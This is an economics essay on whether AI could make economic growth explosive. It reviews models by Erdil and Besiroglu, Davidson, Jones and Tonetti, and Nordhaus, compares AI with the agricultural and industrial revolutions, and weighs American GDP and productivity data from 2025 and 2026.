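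A recent model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti gives very different forecasts depending on the pace of automation. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes their paper as forecasting output 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. The 4 per cent amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. But in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than any of their scenarios allow.

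We can't determine the pace from past data, or learn much about *σ*. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but these measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which may be a poor guide to individual tasks. People may also insist on human teachers or judges. Chess players still earn money although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5 to 10 per cent of current tasks, which would still leave room for enormous growth.

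### Experiments, resources and regulation

Davidson considers unexpected bottlenecks one of the strongest objections. Even a brilliant AI researcher may have to wait for an experiment to finish, and new computers need raw materials that take time to mine and transport. If such delays cannot be shortened, they limit growth no matter how many researchers there are.

Absolute shortages of land and energy seem less of a problem at first. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. Output could therefore grow at least fiftyfold before it ran out of either, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 per cent a year, that would take about 15 years. These limits therefore permit explosive growth, but only for a fairly short time unless each unit of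 output comes to need much less land and energy.

Building factories and power stations takes time too. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could plausibly reach double that peak, or 30 per cent, if AI helps with the building. But China could copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent its own.

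Governments could also restrict how companies train AI or where they use it, for example by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Such a rule would deliberately preserve a weak link. Unreliable AI would have a similar effect, because companies would need people to check its decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that restrictions would have to last for decades in most of the world, despite strong military and commercial incentives, even as better software made powerful AI cheaper to train.

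Their historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints. The government then repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to contain within one country, but weaker evidence about slowing a technology everywhere, since England was never trying to slow its own industry.

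### How likely do they think explosive growth is?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate five "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, but they conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks. If each of the five had a 15 per cent chance of blocking it, each of the four had a 5 per cent chance, and the objections were independent, explosive growth would have only a 36 per cent chance of getting past them all. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which would make that chance higher.

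Their introduction gives even odds that near-complete automation and explosive growth will both happen, which fits their conclusion only if such automation is almost certain this century. Davidson was more cautious in 2021, giving AI-driven explosive growth at least a 10 per cent chance by 2100, with an unstable central estimate of about 25 per cent. He thought it more likely, at about 40 per cent, that growth would slow until the world economy took around 50 years to double. The 10 per cent figure combines a chance of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. AI has improved so quickly since 2021 that the first estimate now looks too low, but that progress does much less to resolve doubts about the second.

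All these probabilities are judgements. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the work, so any forecast extends the models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### AI compared with farming and industry

| | Farming | Industry | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spread | Thousands of years | Decades within a leading country, generations across the world | Wide but shallow use within a few years |
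| What it multiplied | Food from each area of land, and so people | Energy and machinery for each worker | Workers themselves, if AI can do most jobs |
| Who steered it | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | England tried to keep it at home and failed | Governments could restrict it, with uncertain success |
| Delay before output grew faster | Centuries locally, longer for the world | Decades in Britain, longer for the world | No clear effect by 2026 |

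Farming took so long to spread partly because it needed suitable crops and land in each new region. Software doesn't need these, but businesses still have to reorganise around it. According to Davidson, Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to replace steam and water power with electricity and wire up homes. If AI spread ten times as fast, it would take seven years.

People already use AI widely, though not for much of their work. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. About 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. These figures are more than a year old, and usage has probably risen since.

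Earlier machines mostly made workers more productive. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes steam and electricity as multiplying human work and contrasts them with AI that replaces human intelligence. For example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot. Removing the last pilot makes output per pilot infinite, because labour no longer limits the number of flights.

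In one respect, though, AI that reduced the economy's dependence on labour would closely resemble the Industrial Revolution, which reduced its dependence on land. After the Industrial Revolution, the number of people became the new limit on growth, and a new limit could also emerge after AI.

Growth has become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, and one such new limit has appeared in that time. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster still. They settle on a much lower figure because they cannot identify an input likely to create such a limit. That figure seems too confident, since a forecaster in 1800 might well have failed to predict that prosperous people would have fewer children.

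Davidson concedes that people who think a few structural changes accelerated growth have less reason to expect AI to accelerate it again, because their theories don't require lasting feedback between output and ideas.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics should look like if an economic singularity were near. In his model, whether one occurs depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is below 1, computers eventually stop adding to growth, however fast they become. If it is above 1, computing comes to dominate production and growth accelerates without limit. With *σ* at 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth in his simulation exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

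He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them and adds other measures. The table gives its results as of 1 July 2026.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's evidence for it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
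| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside the computer industry | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was a century or more away. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100.

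Newer data hardly change this date. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. If the rest counts as capital's share, that share is 47.3 per cent and would reach 80 per cent in about 2096 at Nordhaus's pace.

The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators and finds strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and no evidence either way in six. It concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation". The two strong results are weaker than they sound because both indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, are continuing upward trends that began long before modern AI. The lab compares each indicator with the range expected if it had stayed around its 2010 level, so the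 continuation of an older trend can count as strong evidence.

Nordhaus's tests are useful for detecting a gradual takeover by computers but much less useful for ruling out a sudden one, because AI that learned to do most jobs would raise *σ*. Extending the trend in capital's share to 2100 assumes that this won't happen.

### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. The GDP growth is fast for the United States, but well within its normal range.

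Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the building boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by November 2026, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices raises the estimate to about 0.6 per cent. These are one-off increases in the level of GDP, spread over more than two years.

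A year earlier, Furman had calculated that without data centres and information-processing technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. The two results are compatible because the older one removes the investment from the total, while the newer one uses a Federal Reserve model to estimate how the whole economy would have behaved without the boom. Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, so 0.3 per cent may be too low. The estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large".

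Productivity figures are more encouraging but hard to interpret. Output per hour in American business rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, revised up from the 2.1 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous twelve years. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so productivity growth has returned to about its long-run average.

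Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 official statisticians cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing, so fewer workers had produced it than previously thought. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees the beginning of an AI take-off in these figures, but another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation.

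Slok's view has better support so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on total productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Working existing staff and equipment harder can also raise output per hour for a while. After correcting for this, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that total factor productivity grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. This measure is noisy over a single year, so the figure doesn't prove that AI has had no effect.

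The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital equipment in 2025 and planned to spend roughly twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer that such spending makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Investors are betting on a large gain in that one sector, which doesn't require explosive growth in the whole economy.

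Surveys of economists have mostly covered the near future. In a University of Chicago poll described in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, almost 60 per cent of 45 economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on prices and borrowing costs over the next two years. Expectations of explosive growth should raise interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. But a two-year forecast is little guide to what these economists expect by 2050.

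### Faster AI and faster growth

AI can improve very quickly without making the economy grow faster. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. In its account of Jones's work, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly while their effect on total growth remains modest.

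Slow growth in total output can also hide large benefits. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease is compatible with AI transforming broad sectors of the economy and greatly raising living standards. If AI made medical advice nearly free, people would be much better off even if most of their spending then shifted to things that stayed expensive.

The most direct evidence for the analogy would be a sign that machines were beginning to make more machines without people. The Stanford lab looks for this in electronics. It traces how much of each dollar spent on the industry's products goes to capital rather than labour along the whole supply chain. A capital share close to 100 per cent would mean that machines were reproducing with hardly any human work, much as a growing population once produced its own workers. The share is currently flat or falling slightly.

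Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI, as well as those that build it, would also support the analogy, especially if it continued after the data-centre boom ended. Research that advanced faster with hardly any people involved would support it too. The analogy would look much weaker if AI did most research for a decade or two and productivity grew no faster, or if spending kept shifting to tasks that AI could not do. A few more years of ordinary growth would be weak evidence either way, because even models that end in explosive growth begin with slow growth while people still do many essential tasks.
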